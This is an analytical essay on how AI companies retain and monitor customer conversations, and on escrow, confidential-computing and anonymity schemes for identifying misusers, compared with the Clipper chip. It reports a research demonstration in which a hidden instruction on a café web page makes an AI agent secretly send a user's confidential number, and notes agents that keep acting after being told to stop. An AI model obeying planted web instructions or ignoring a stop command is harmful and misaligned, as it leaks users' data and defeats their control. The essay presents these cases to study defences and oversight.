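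Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a system that adds an entry to an eligible customer's activity feed every time an Anthropic employee views that customer's retained data. Anthropic employees may view the data only for a safety review or to respond to an incident. Unlike the logs of Clipper's escrow agents, these entries go to the organisation whose data was viewed, though not necessarily to the employee there who typed the prompt.

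### OpenAI's signal without the text

OpenAI answered on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing, the system that examines related conversations and passes on to OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems. A customer who thinks the software has made a mistake can show OpenAI the text.

This puts the burden of a mistake on the customer. OpenAI can act on a label such as "cyber, severe", and a security company that was testing its client's network might then have to reveal the client's secrets to regain access.

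The rule that staff never see the content has one exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its software flags as such and has people review them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that this applies even to customers with zero retention. A company's promise not to look is therefore limited by its legal duty to report, which a legislature could extend to other material.

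The preview also left a technical problem, because ordinary software can't search encrypted text for signs of an attack. A program has to decrypt the conversations first, and whoever controls that program could in principle change it to send out more than a label. OpenAI promised a white paper for September. In late November, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) still described the safety system only in general terms and cited no such paper.

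### Logs in the customer's own cloud

Anthropic changed course on 1 September, announcing in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that businesses would be able to keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts. It had consulted more than 100 businesses, including the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Many of these firms must follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or unpublished financial information, and they wanted their own cleared staff to review anything suspicious.

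Customers can choose any of three options: their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of recent traffic for attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons and for signs of stolen passwords or access keys. It sends its flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look at the conversation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* names Munish Kumar Sharma of Wells Fargo as one of the bankers who helped shape the system. The bank summarised it by saying, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

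Sending the flags to the customer works well if a thief is using the customer's account, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials. But if the customer is the attacker, for example a front company, it would receive the warning about itself. Anthropic may still have some information in that case. Under its zero-retention agreements, it has kept the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that sort requests into harmless and suspicious, to enforce its rules.

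The system arrived roughly on time. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. By December, Anthropic's developer documentation listed the arrangement alongside the older ones and called the stored records "Sealed Safety Data". Customers who use it lose some features. For example, they cannot submit new batches of requests for later processing or use Anthropic's hosted agents.

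While they waited, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no retention. Anthropic presumably judged the risk tolerable for that group, but the concession fits poorly with its earlier argument that retention was essential.

The newsletter Popular AI objected to the plan before the announcement, when only a Reuters report of it was public. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) argued that where a compulsory copy is stored and whether it has to exist are separate questions. A court can order a bank to hand over a log as easily as it can order Anthropic to. Moving the log to the bank's cloud does help the bank, which would learn of the order and could fight it. It does less for the bank's employees and clients, who now depend on the bank to resist.

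### What a customer's key controls

A key that the customer holds works differently from a share in an escrow. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that the customer creates a key in a key-management service run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Anthropic uses it to encrypt stored data. Anthropic keeps no copy of the key. In practice, its software encrypts the data with other keys and uses the service to lock and unlock those.

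The permissions template that customers copy from Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* lets Anthropic's software encrypt and decrypt with the customer's key, provided that each request carries the customer's organisation number. Anthropic does not have to ask again for each record. The customer's cloud provider logs every use of the key, so the customer can spot unusual use afterwards. The customer can also disable the key, and within about an hour Anthropic can no longer decrypt anything the key protects.

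The customer can therefore cut off access to all the data, but does not decide on each record as a key holder in threshold decryption does. The arrangement shares the main weakness of a split that requires every part, because nobody can recover the data if the customer deletes its key.

The key also encrypts the content but not the logs that show who did what, which is the reverse of the hospital example. In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic listed activity feeds and audit logs among the data that the customer's key does not encrypt, so that companies could still meet their legal duties after disabling the key.

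Companies that build their own products on Claude can give Anthropic something closer to a pseudonymised record. Anthropic suggests that they attach a user identifier to each request they send, so that it can report exactly which user broke its rules. It advises them to hash the identifier first, which means converting it into a scrambled code that is impractical to reverse. Anthropic then has the conversation and the code, and the company knows whose code it is.

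Hashing alone gives weak protection because the same email address always produces the same code, so anyone with a list of a million addresses can hash them all and look for a match. The company can prevent this by mixing a secret value into every identifier before hashing it. But the company can still unmask a user whenever it likes, or refuse to, and no outside body has a say in the decision.

### Running the model where the provider can't look

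Customer-held keys protect data in storage, but the model still has to read the prompt. On 25 November Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. According to Faisal, the customers' prompts and answers stay encrypted until they reach isolated hardware that OpenAI's own engineers cannot look into. OpenAI first presented the product at its developer conference on 29 September and has given no date for general release.

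The technique is called confidential computing. It generally works as follows:

1. A processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts everything in it, so that the operator of the machine sees only ciphertext.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program in that area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
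4. If they match, the customer encrypts the data so that only the protected area can decrypt it.

The check in the second and third steps is called attestation. It could solve the puzzle of Private Safety Processing, because a customer could confirm that the program reading its conversations sends out only a label. Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI made a similar case in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, arguing that encryption, attestation and related tools can improve safety and privacy together.

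Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. Someone independent has to inspect the program initially and after each update, since every update changes the fingerprint. The customer must also trust the chip. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on the memory of recent Intel and AMD servers and extract the keys that sign the fingerprints. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud provider's staff have.

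An attested program could in principle guard a name as well as a conversation, but the pilot doesn't do this.

| | 30-day retention (Anthropic, June) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI, August) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic, September) | Private Inference (OpenAI, November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI | The customer, if it chooses | Concerns processing, not storage |
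| Who holds the key | Anthropic, unless the customer supplies one | The customer | The customer, if it chooses | Data is readable only inside the isolated hardware |
| What reads the content | Anthropic's software, then approved reviewers after a flag | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software, then the customer's staff | The model, with Private Safety Processing alongside |
| What leaves | Flagged conversations go to the reviewers | Type and severity go to OpenAI, the full alert to the customer | Flags go to the customer | The answer goes to the customer |
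| Who can name the individual | The customer, or Anthropic if the text reveals it | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Who is covered | Businesses that had zero retention | Eligible businesses | Eligible businesses | A small group of businesses |

In each case the AI company knows which organisation is its customer, and that organisation can usually work out which employee or client was responsible. If the organisation has thousands of users, the AI company can't identify the person from the organisation's name alone. Cognition, a customer of one AI company, said of the September system that "customer data and identities never leave our side". But the two parties have a contract and both want to avoid bad publicity, unlike the mutually suspicious individuals Shamir described.

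A person with a consumer account has no organisation between them and the AI company. OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and Anthropic's do not apply to its consumer plans. The company has the text, the account details and the payment record, and it alone decides whether to connect them.

### When the company decides to call the police

In August 2025 OpenAI described how it decided whether to report a user to the police. When its software detected a user planning to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversation. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company might refer the case. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

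Six months later this policy became a national controversy in Canada. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its software flagged conversations about gun violence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk, and it contacted the police only after the shooting.

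Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and families of victims sued. OpenAI told the government that it had changed its rules and would have reported the account under the new ones. It also disclosed that the killer had opened a second account after the ban.

A split key would not have corrected the original decision. OpenAI had detected and read the conversations, and nothing stopped it from looking up the account. Its employees disagreed about whether to report it, and under the rule in the hospital example, the five bodies would have received the case only if the company had chosen to send it. They might then have taken the threat more seriously than the company did, but they might equally have asked for more evidence. Three of them would have had to agree before the police got a name.

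A more predictable drawback arises when a banned person opens a second account. To check for this, a provider compares names, payment cards and devices across accounts. If a split key encrypted those fields, the provider's staff could not compare them without help from the key holders.

Reporting more cases would also send police to more innocent users. Suppose a service has 800 million users and its reviewers wrongly refer one in a million each year. Police would visit 800 people a year who were writing a thriller or venting about a colleague. Independent key holders could catch some of these mistakes, which is perhaps the best argument for them in this setting. To do so, they would need to see the conversation and decide within hours whether the threat was real.

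### When a court or an investigator asks

Police can also ask the company for user data. Anthropic's reports on government requests distinguish requests for content, requests for other records and emergency disclosures. The name on an account belongs in the second group, so the authorities can request it without requesting any prompts.

In October 2025 *Forbes* described what it believed was the first known federal warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over information about whoever had typed particular prompts into ChatGPT. Homeland Security investigators obtained it after the suspected administrator of several child abuse websites told an undercover agent online about using ChatGPT and repeated some of the prompts. *Forbes* reported that the investigators had identified the suspect from other clues in the conversation.

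Of these cases, this one most resembles the unmasking in the hospital example, because the investigators had the text and wanted to identify the user. If the key had been split, OpenAI could have found the record but not the name, and the investigators would have needed orders against at least three key holders. Splitting the key would not have protected a suspect who had revealed his identity elsewhere. A judge could also have signed three orders instead of one, unless some of the holders were in countries where the judge had no power.

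Civil courts have reached far more users. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers followed. To learn how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, they needed to see what it had written for ordinary people. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, ordered OpenAI to keep even deleted chats. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September. The order did not affect business customers with zero retention, because OpenAI did not store their chats.

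The publishers then asked for a sample of 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million. When OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant results, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges relied on the removal of personal details and on a protective order that limited who could see the chats and for what purpose.

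Encrypting the names under a split key would have changed little here, because the publishers wanted the text rather than the names, and the risk to users lay in what they had written about themselves. It might have reassured people that OpenAI's lawyers could not restore the names on their own, but it would not have protected someone who described their divorce in a chat and named the town. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting prompts barely reduced re-identification, which suggests that such clues are hard to remove with software.

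A preservation order could defeat a monthly key change, which works only if the key holders destroy their old shares. If a court can forbid a company to delete chats, it could presumably forbid key holders in its jurisdiction to delete their old shares.

### Is the record worth the risk?

Anthropic's case for keeping records is strongest for the threats it describes in most detail. A thief using a stolen access key looks like the legitimate owner in any single request, and can be detected only by comparison with the owner's past behaviour. OpenAI adds a risk that doesn't involve malicious users. An AI agent may keep acting after its user has told it to stop, and software can detect this only by following the whole task.

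But these are arguments for letting software compare conversations over a few weeks. They don't show that the company's employees need to read those conversations, and both companies implicitly accepted this when they moved the reading to customers' staff. They also don't explain why consumers should have less protection than banks. The practical reason is probably that a bank can run its own storage and investigate its own employees, while consumers have no organization between them and the provider to do either. A bank can also take its business elsewhere, and more than a hundred large customers negotiating together have influence that individual subscribers lack.

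The main argument against keeping records is that they leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. That summer, ChatGPT conversations that people had shared by link appeared in Google's search results, and OpenAI removed the feature that had allowed it.

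Encrypting names would have helped in the DeepSeek case, at least for users whose chats did not identify them. It would not have helped the people whose shared chats appeared in Google, because the search engine had only the text of the chats, which was what embarrassed them.

Other leaks have exposed identities without the conversations. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats, and it may have revealed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. In November 2025 a thief copied the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, an outside company that tracked its website traffic. An escrowed log would not have protected either group, because the names came from the payment system and from Mixpanel's files.

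## 2024–2026: published proposals for AI users and agents, compared with Clipper

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a role for outside key holders in naming a user, and researchers may not have designed one either. Seven searches of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, found no paper from 2024 or later that applies threshold escrow to AI misuse logs. The searches did not cover the cryptographers' own archive, forums or the wider web, so such a design may exist elsewhere. Several published designs are similar. Some split keys inside AI systems, and others limit what a provider learns or hold users accountable without naming them.

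### Split keys in neighbouring systems

Two designs split keys to protect the content of AI work. *TRUST* (2026) is a framework for outside auditors who check an AI system's reasoning. To keep anyone from copying that reasoning, it encrypts each step with a separate key. An auditor gets only the keys to one step and the steps immediately before it, and a k-of-n rule stops a colluding minority from obtaining the rest. *EigenAI* (2026) lets outsiders check that an operator ran a model correctly, and divides the key to users' encrypted requests into shares. It issues new shares at intervals, and its rules forbid reassembling retired keys. This is weaker than destroying the old shares, because whoever controls the rules could change them.

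Two other designs can identify people other than chatbot users. *VeilAudit* (2025) encrypts the original key of a blockchain wallet so that any t of n authorities can reveal it together. *VeilFL* (2026) deals with federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. If an anonymous participant misbehaves, one group of key holders can recover a tag that links that participant's faults. A second group can then recover the participant's entry in a directory, but should do so only after a fixed number of linked faults. The cryptography prevents too small a group from recovering the entry but does not enforce the number of faults, so a large enough group of dishonest key holders could recover it after the first fault.

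The closest use of secret sharing for customers of an AI service is a payment scheme described by Crapis and Buterin in *ZK API Usage Credits*. It would let a user pay in advance for thousands of requests without the provider learning who sent them or which ones came from the same user. The user picks a secret key, pays a deposit into a program on a blockchain and registers a scrambled form of the key. Each request uses up a numbered ticket and includes a zero-knowledge proof that the deposit covers the cost, along with one point on a straight line whose height at x = 0 is the secret key. The line's slope depends on the key and the ticket number, and the point's position on the line depends on the text of the request.

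In the modulo-17 arithmetic used earlier, suppose the key is 11 and the slope is 8. A request with x = 2 gives the provider the point (2, 10), which fits every possible key. If the user spends the same ticket again on a request with x = 5, the provider also gets the point (5, 0). The two points determine the line, so the provider can calculate that the key is 11.

This is Shamir's rule with a threshold of two, but without key holders. The user creates the shares and the provider collects them, so cheating reveals the secret. The exposed key identifies the cheater's deposit, and the provider can claim the money. The key does not reveal a legal name.

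The arithmetic responds only to a reused ticket, not to a request's content. For prohibited requests, such as instructions for building a weapon, Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit that the provider can destroy but not keep. A false accusation therefore earns the provider nothing, and the public can see how often it destroys deposits. The user stays anonymous throughout. One commenter on the proposal wrote that a long-term user's prompts would identify them anyway. Another, a former machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, pointed out that the length and timing of the answers could let the provider link one person's requests. A third built a demonstration without the rate limit or the penalty for breaking it.

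### Declaring a disclosure before making it

CORDE, which Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, presented in November, starts from confidential computing, so the provider's engineers cannot read the conversation. Some information still has to leave the isolated hardware. An AI agent sends queries to websites, and the provider may need a safety warning or a diagnosis of a fault. CORDE allows this only in a fixed order:

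1. The program that runs the model prepares a record of the user, the exact data, the recipient and the reason.
2. A ledger in separate isolated hardware stores the record and confirms that it has done so.
3. The program sends the data.

If the ledger doesn't confirm the entry, CORDE doesn't release the data. With earlier public ledgers for surveillance orders, a company could skip the entry. CORDE prevents this as long as the hardware is sound and runs the program that independent reviewers have examined. Users can also check that the ledger they read is the one the program writes to, so the provider cannot show them a different ledger with entries left out.

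Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with an attack on an AI agent. A user gave the agent a confidential reference number and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address, and the agent obeyed without telling the user. The ledger showed the user exactly what the agent had sent. A second AI agent then investigated the leak inside the isolated hardware and sent the provider a report that identified the cause but omitted the number.

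In a larger test, an agent carried out 723 tasks that involved frequent calls to outside services. Recording every disclosure added 0.44% to the average time per task, and each of the 13,402 calls matched a record in the ledger. The ledger could store about 880 records a second. When the ledger was deliberately made to fail, the system withheld the data as intended.

CORDE, which is not a threshold scheme, divides the work between two programs. The provider operates both, and no outside body has to agree to a disclosure. The ledger software can use key shares to recover from a disaster, but Shiina and colleagues chose not to rely on this, so users can no longer retrieve their records if too many of the ledger's machines fail at once.

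The provider could also technically comply by declaring data in a code that only it understands. Shiina and colleagues assume a provider would avoid this because the suspicious record would remain for others to find. That seems reasonable for a company that depends on its customers' trust, but less so if a government has secretly ordered the company to cooperate.

The user's right to read the ledger would let an innocent person see that the software had reported them, but it would let an attacker under investigation see the same thing. Micali worried that trustees might warn a suspect, and here the system itself would give that warning.

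The paper also adds details missing from what OpenAI has said about Private Safety Processing. Shiina and colleagues cite the promised white paper, dated 22 September 2026. They say that each review may release only predefined signals of limited size, but that how much a long series of reviews reveals in total remains an open problem.

### Two agencies with half the answer each

China's identity system for AI agents divides the power to name someone between two institutions. People who built and run the system describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. An agent here is software that acts for a person, for example by buying goods or booking appointments. The system, which they call split-knowledge binding, works as follows:

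1. The owner proves their identity once, with a face check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a government institute, a reference number instead of the name.
3. The centre links this number to the public key of each agent that the owner registers.
4. When the agent calls an online service that demands accountability, it proves that a verified person stands behind it. The service keeps the proof but does not learn the name.

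To identify the owner, a legal authority first orders the centre to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to match the number to a name. Neither agency can identify the owner alone, and no company can do so at all. But the builders say this is not a threshold scheme. Each agency holds a readable table, and the law and the agencies' own procedures keep the two tables apart.

The builders acknowledge that the Chinese state can compel both agencies, and nothing technical prevents it from joining the tables in bulk. Each agency may log its own step, but no one can combine the two logs to audit a complete trace, because an auditor who could would also be able to identify people. The system does not notify the people it identifies.

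The builders say that a cryptographic threshold would have meant rebuilding the ministry's national service, which already returned reference numbers. They add that a threshold scheme requires many institutions to manage keys, and that the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway. The last reason applies to any country that puts its own agencies in charge of the shares.

They also answer Abelson and colleagues' case against exceptional access. They consider the danger of a single valuable target solved, because a thief who robs one agency gets only half of a pair, which is useless without the other half. They claim only a partial answer to the objection about complexity, and none to the objection that building such a system makes surveillance normal. Their test is whether courts really restrain the tracing authority. Where courts do not, they advise "do not deploy escrow here".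 They decline to judge whether China passes.

The system can also cut off all of an owner's agents without naming the owner. Only authorised government agencies may request this, but the builders have not decided which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal.

The paper reports internal testing and a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, but no measurements from real use. The builders promise to publish how often authorities use the tracing power, if government rules allow. They also commit not to treat a count of zero as proof of success, since it could mean only that few people had signed up. Outsiders cannot reproduce the system or inspect it independently.

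### Sharing the attack instead of the attacker

Services can warn one another about misuse without exchanging names. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, consider a company such as Microsoft, where they work, that runs several AI services under separate privacy rules. If one service detects an attempt to trick its model, the rules may forbid it to show the prompt to the others. BinaryShield sends them a fingerprint of the prompt instead:

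1. Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. A model turns the remaining text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The program reduces each number to one bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise.
4. The program flips some of the bits at random.

Other services fingerprint their own past prompts in the same way and look for any that differ in few enough bits. They report back only the number of matches. At the main setting, the program flips about 92 of the 768 bits (about 12%).

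Gill and colleagues tested this on attack prompts that another AI model had paraphrased. BinaryShield scored 0.94 on a scale that combines false alarms and missed matches, where 1 is perfect, while SimHash, an older fingerprinting method, scored 0.77. With much more noise (about 336 flipped bits), BinaryShield's score fell to 0.65. In a test meant to resemble a large company's logs, it found the matching attack in 79.2% of cases, which was 93% of the rate without privacy protection.

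The noise makes a prompt hard to reconstruct, but it cannot hide the prompt's general meaning, because the matching depends on it. The formal privacy guarantee covers one bit at a time and is much weaker for the whole fingerprint. Two prompts on different subjects differ in so many bits that they remain easy to tell apart after modest noise is added.

BinaryShield is a tool for detecting misuse, and it shows that services can compare suspicious prompts without sharing anyone's identity. It does not split a key and has no key holders. Its "threshold" is the largest number of differing bits that still counts as a match. It might miss the attacker in the hospital example, because Gill and colleagues tested single prompts and that attack would show only across several evenings.

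### Proving that a user is a person

Personhood credentials go further, because nobody can reveal a holder's name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) worried about AI systems that pose as large numbers of people. In *Personhood credentials*, they propose that a trusted institution, such as a tax office, give each eligible person one digital credential. The holder can then prove to a website that a real person is behind the account without revealing who.

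The proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that the person appear at each website under a different pseudonym. Even if the issuer and all the websites pool their records, they cannot trace someone's activity or connect the pseudonyms. In the terms of identity escrow, the proposal has no opener, so it has no secret to divide among key holders and isn't a threshold scheme.

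A website can still ban someone, because the same credential always produces the same pseudonym on that site. A provider that required such a credential could therefore have refused the Tumbler Ridge killer's second account without knowing the person's name. But it could not have given the police a name. Adler and colleagues also expect there to be several issuers, so a person might hold more than one credential.

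Adler and colleagues proposed a concept but did not test a system. Two years later, *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) still described personhood credentials as undeployed. Porcelli's proposal builds on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer residents. A person shows an identity document to one issuer, receives a limited number of anonymous tokens, and spends one at each website. The website learns only that the token is valid. It gets no pseudonym, so it cannot recognise a banned user who returns with another token. Limiting each person to one identity per website would require wallet features that do not yet exist.

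### When the text gives the name away

All these designs control a key, a table or a credential, but none can stop the provider from working out who wrote a text it can read. Pham and colleagues studied services that pass prompts to an AI company without the sender's name. The company then has the text without the name, as it would with an escrowed log.

Pham and colleagues used two collections of real conversations. WildChat contained 172,509 conversations between 25,357 users and OpenAI's models, and SWE-Chat contained 3,989 conversations between 146 users and coding agents. The researchers sorted each collection by date, treated the latest quarter as anonymous and let the simulated provider keep names for the rest. They had removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from the coding conversations, so the matches did not depend on these obvious clues. The matches did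 not require long texts either, since half of the WildChat conversations contained 45 words or fewer from the user, and half of the coding ones 58 or fewer.

Random guessing matched at most 5% of the coding users and 1% of the chat users, far fewer than the simulated provider did. Matching became less reliable when the named conversations were several months older than the anonymous ones. A longer history did not necessarily help, because it also added more people to choose from.

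A provider that introduced escrow tomorrow would be in a similar situation. It would encrypt the names on new records but still hold years of old records with names attached. The old records would become somewhat less useful for matching over time, so the protection would be weakest at the start.

The provider could also group anonymous conversations by author without having any named ones from those people. Pham and colleagues measured how many of the conversations grouped together had the same author, and how many of each author's conversations ended up in the same group. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the groupings scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random groups. Removing the stable code from each record would therefore not fully prevent the provider from linking a person's conversations.

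The researchers tried three defences. The first rewrote every prompt in a formal style. The second replaced names with placeholders and removed signatures, emoji and catchphrases. The third added a passage meant to mislead the matching software about the conversation's topic. None greatly changed how many users the provider could identify, although the third made grouping harder. One successful match is enough to expose a user, so a defence has to disguise all of their conversations. A provider that knew about the third defence could also look for the added passage.

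These results show a danger to privacy, but the matches would be poor evidence against anyone, because up to one in ten newcomers were wrongly matched to a known user. A company that used this method to bypass the key holders would sometimes accuse the wrong person, without the key holders there to catch the mistake.

### The right name and the wrong person

Key holders may open a record correctly and still find the wrong person's name, because an attacker who steals an account leaves the victim's name in the log. Vercel's *Protecting against token theft* describes attackers who use other people's paid access to AI models and resell it at a discount. Vercel sells a defence against this, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger, but it says it has seen such attacks on its own services. If the thief resells the access, the prompts may come from a buyer whose only link to the named person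 is the thief.

An attacker can also pay or pressure a real person to register. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* calls such a person a "straw principal" and predicts a black market in verified accounts, because every earlier system of real-name registration has produced one. China's system checks a person's face once and then lets them register any number of agents, so one straw principal can supply an attacker indefinitely. Repeating the check for every agent would make this harder, but it would also burden honest owners.

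Credentials without names have the same weakness. Porcelli reports that users of Idena, which verified people by having them all take a test at the same time, rented their keys to people who controlled many identities at once.

Cryptography does little to ensure that the revealed name is the attacker's. Group signatures stop a dishonest manager from framing a member, but a front person's registration is real, and a thief with a stolen signing key produces valid signatures. The name is therefore a lead for investigators, not proof of who committed the crime. Key holders who treated it as proof might expose a victim of theft to a police raid. Because attackers choose whose account to use, the name may be more likely to be wrong when the crime is more serious.

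### Clipper's problems in an AI log

Others have already compared AI oversight with the escrow debates of the 1990s. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions Clipper when discussing how governments might monitor AI chips, and warns that officials could gain wide access to information about companies and the public. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) considers AI assistants that read encrypted messages. Even if everyone agreed the assistant was useful, other parties could use its access to track people.

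Both warnings are about information that outsiders could not otherwise get. An AI service log is different because the provider already sees the conversation, unless confidential computing prevents it. The table applies Clipper's main problems to a log in which several outside bodies hold shares of the key to the users' names.

| Clipper's problem | In an escrowed AI log | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users could bypass the escrow field | Weakened | The provider fills in the name, so users cannot forge the field, but they can use a stolen account or a front person |
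| The key holders depended on one government | Carried over | A threshold counts the holders who agree and cannot make them independent |
| The cipher was secret | Absent | Published threshold methods need no secret cipher |
| Users chose alternatives | Carried over for attackers, weakened for others | Open-weight models leave no record with a provider, but most consumers would gain privacy from escrow |
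| The wider system would have been too large | Weakened | One company's log is far smaller than a whole country's communications, though many police forces may ask for names |
| Insiders could abuse their access | Carried over | Key holders can collude, and the provider's staff may see both text and name |

The first row changes because the provider now controls the field. Stolen accounts and front persons have much the same effect as Clipper's borrowed fields, and the provider could now also supply false names.

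China's agent system shows how easily the second problem can return. Like Clipper, it relies on two agencies of the same state, even though its builders had thirty years of criticism to draw on and cite much of it. They adopted this arrangement because it fitted existing institutions. A provider looking for key holders would be tempted to do the same, since a regulator or a court is much easier to recruit than a rival government's agency or a hostile campaign group.

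Clipper's cipher was kept secret so that people could not use it without escrow. AI providers do not need that secrecy, because they can refuse to serve anyone whose name is not in escrow. They may still keep secret the rules their software uses to flag suspicious conversations, and they have good reason to, since attackers who knew the rules could evade them. That software determines whose names reach the key holders, but a review of the key splitting alone would miss it, much as the published review of Clipper missed the parts that failed.

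Migration to services without escrow is the hardest problem to judge. Clipper's buyers could choose encryption without government access. Most consumers of AI services would gain some privacy from escrow, because the company can already connect their names to their conversations and would lose some of that power. Businesses with zero data retention would see escrow as a loss, because it would create a record that does not exist today.

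People who intend harm have a much stronger reason to leave. Adler and colleagues note that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make large-scale misuse harder to prevent. A reader of Crapis and Buterin's proposal estimated that the hardware to run one of the best models at home costs on the order of $50,000. That would deter a teenager but not a criminal group, and a smaller model may be good enough for many attacks. Escrow would therefore mostly reach people who are careless or acting on impulse, along with those who need the provider's strongest model. Few people of any kind used Clipper, whereas escrow at an AI service could cover the people who already use it.

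Scale is a smaller obstacle than it was in the 1990s. CORDE's ledger stored hundreds of records a second on three small servers, so computers can easily handle the record-keeping for a name escrow. But if three bodies have to read and discuss each case, the number of names they can responsibly release is limited by how many staff they have. A surge in requests would put them under pressure to approve cases without reading them.

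AI services have a wider group of insiders than Clipper did. Clipper's escrow agents held shares of keys but did not hear the calls, and AT&T, which sold the telephones, could not listen to the calls either. An AI company's reviewers may have the text, the account table and the skill to match the two.

Confidential computing would protect the encrypted name much better, because the provider's staff could no longer read the conversation and guess its author from the text. But it would also hide the evidence that the key holders need. They would have to decide based on a label from the provider's software, or someone would have to release the conversation to them. Releasing the conversation would extend the escrow from identity to content, which is much closer to what Clipper's critics opposed.
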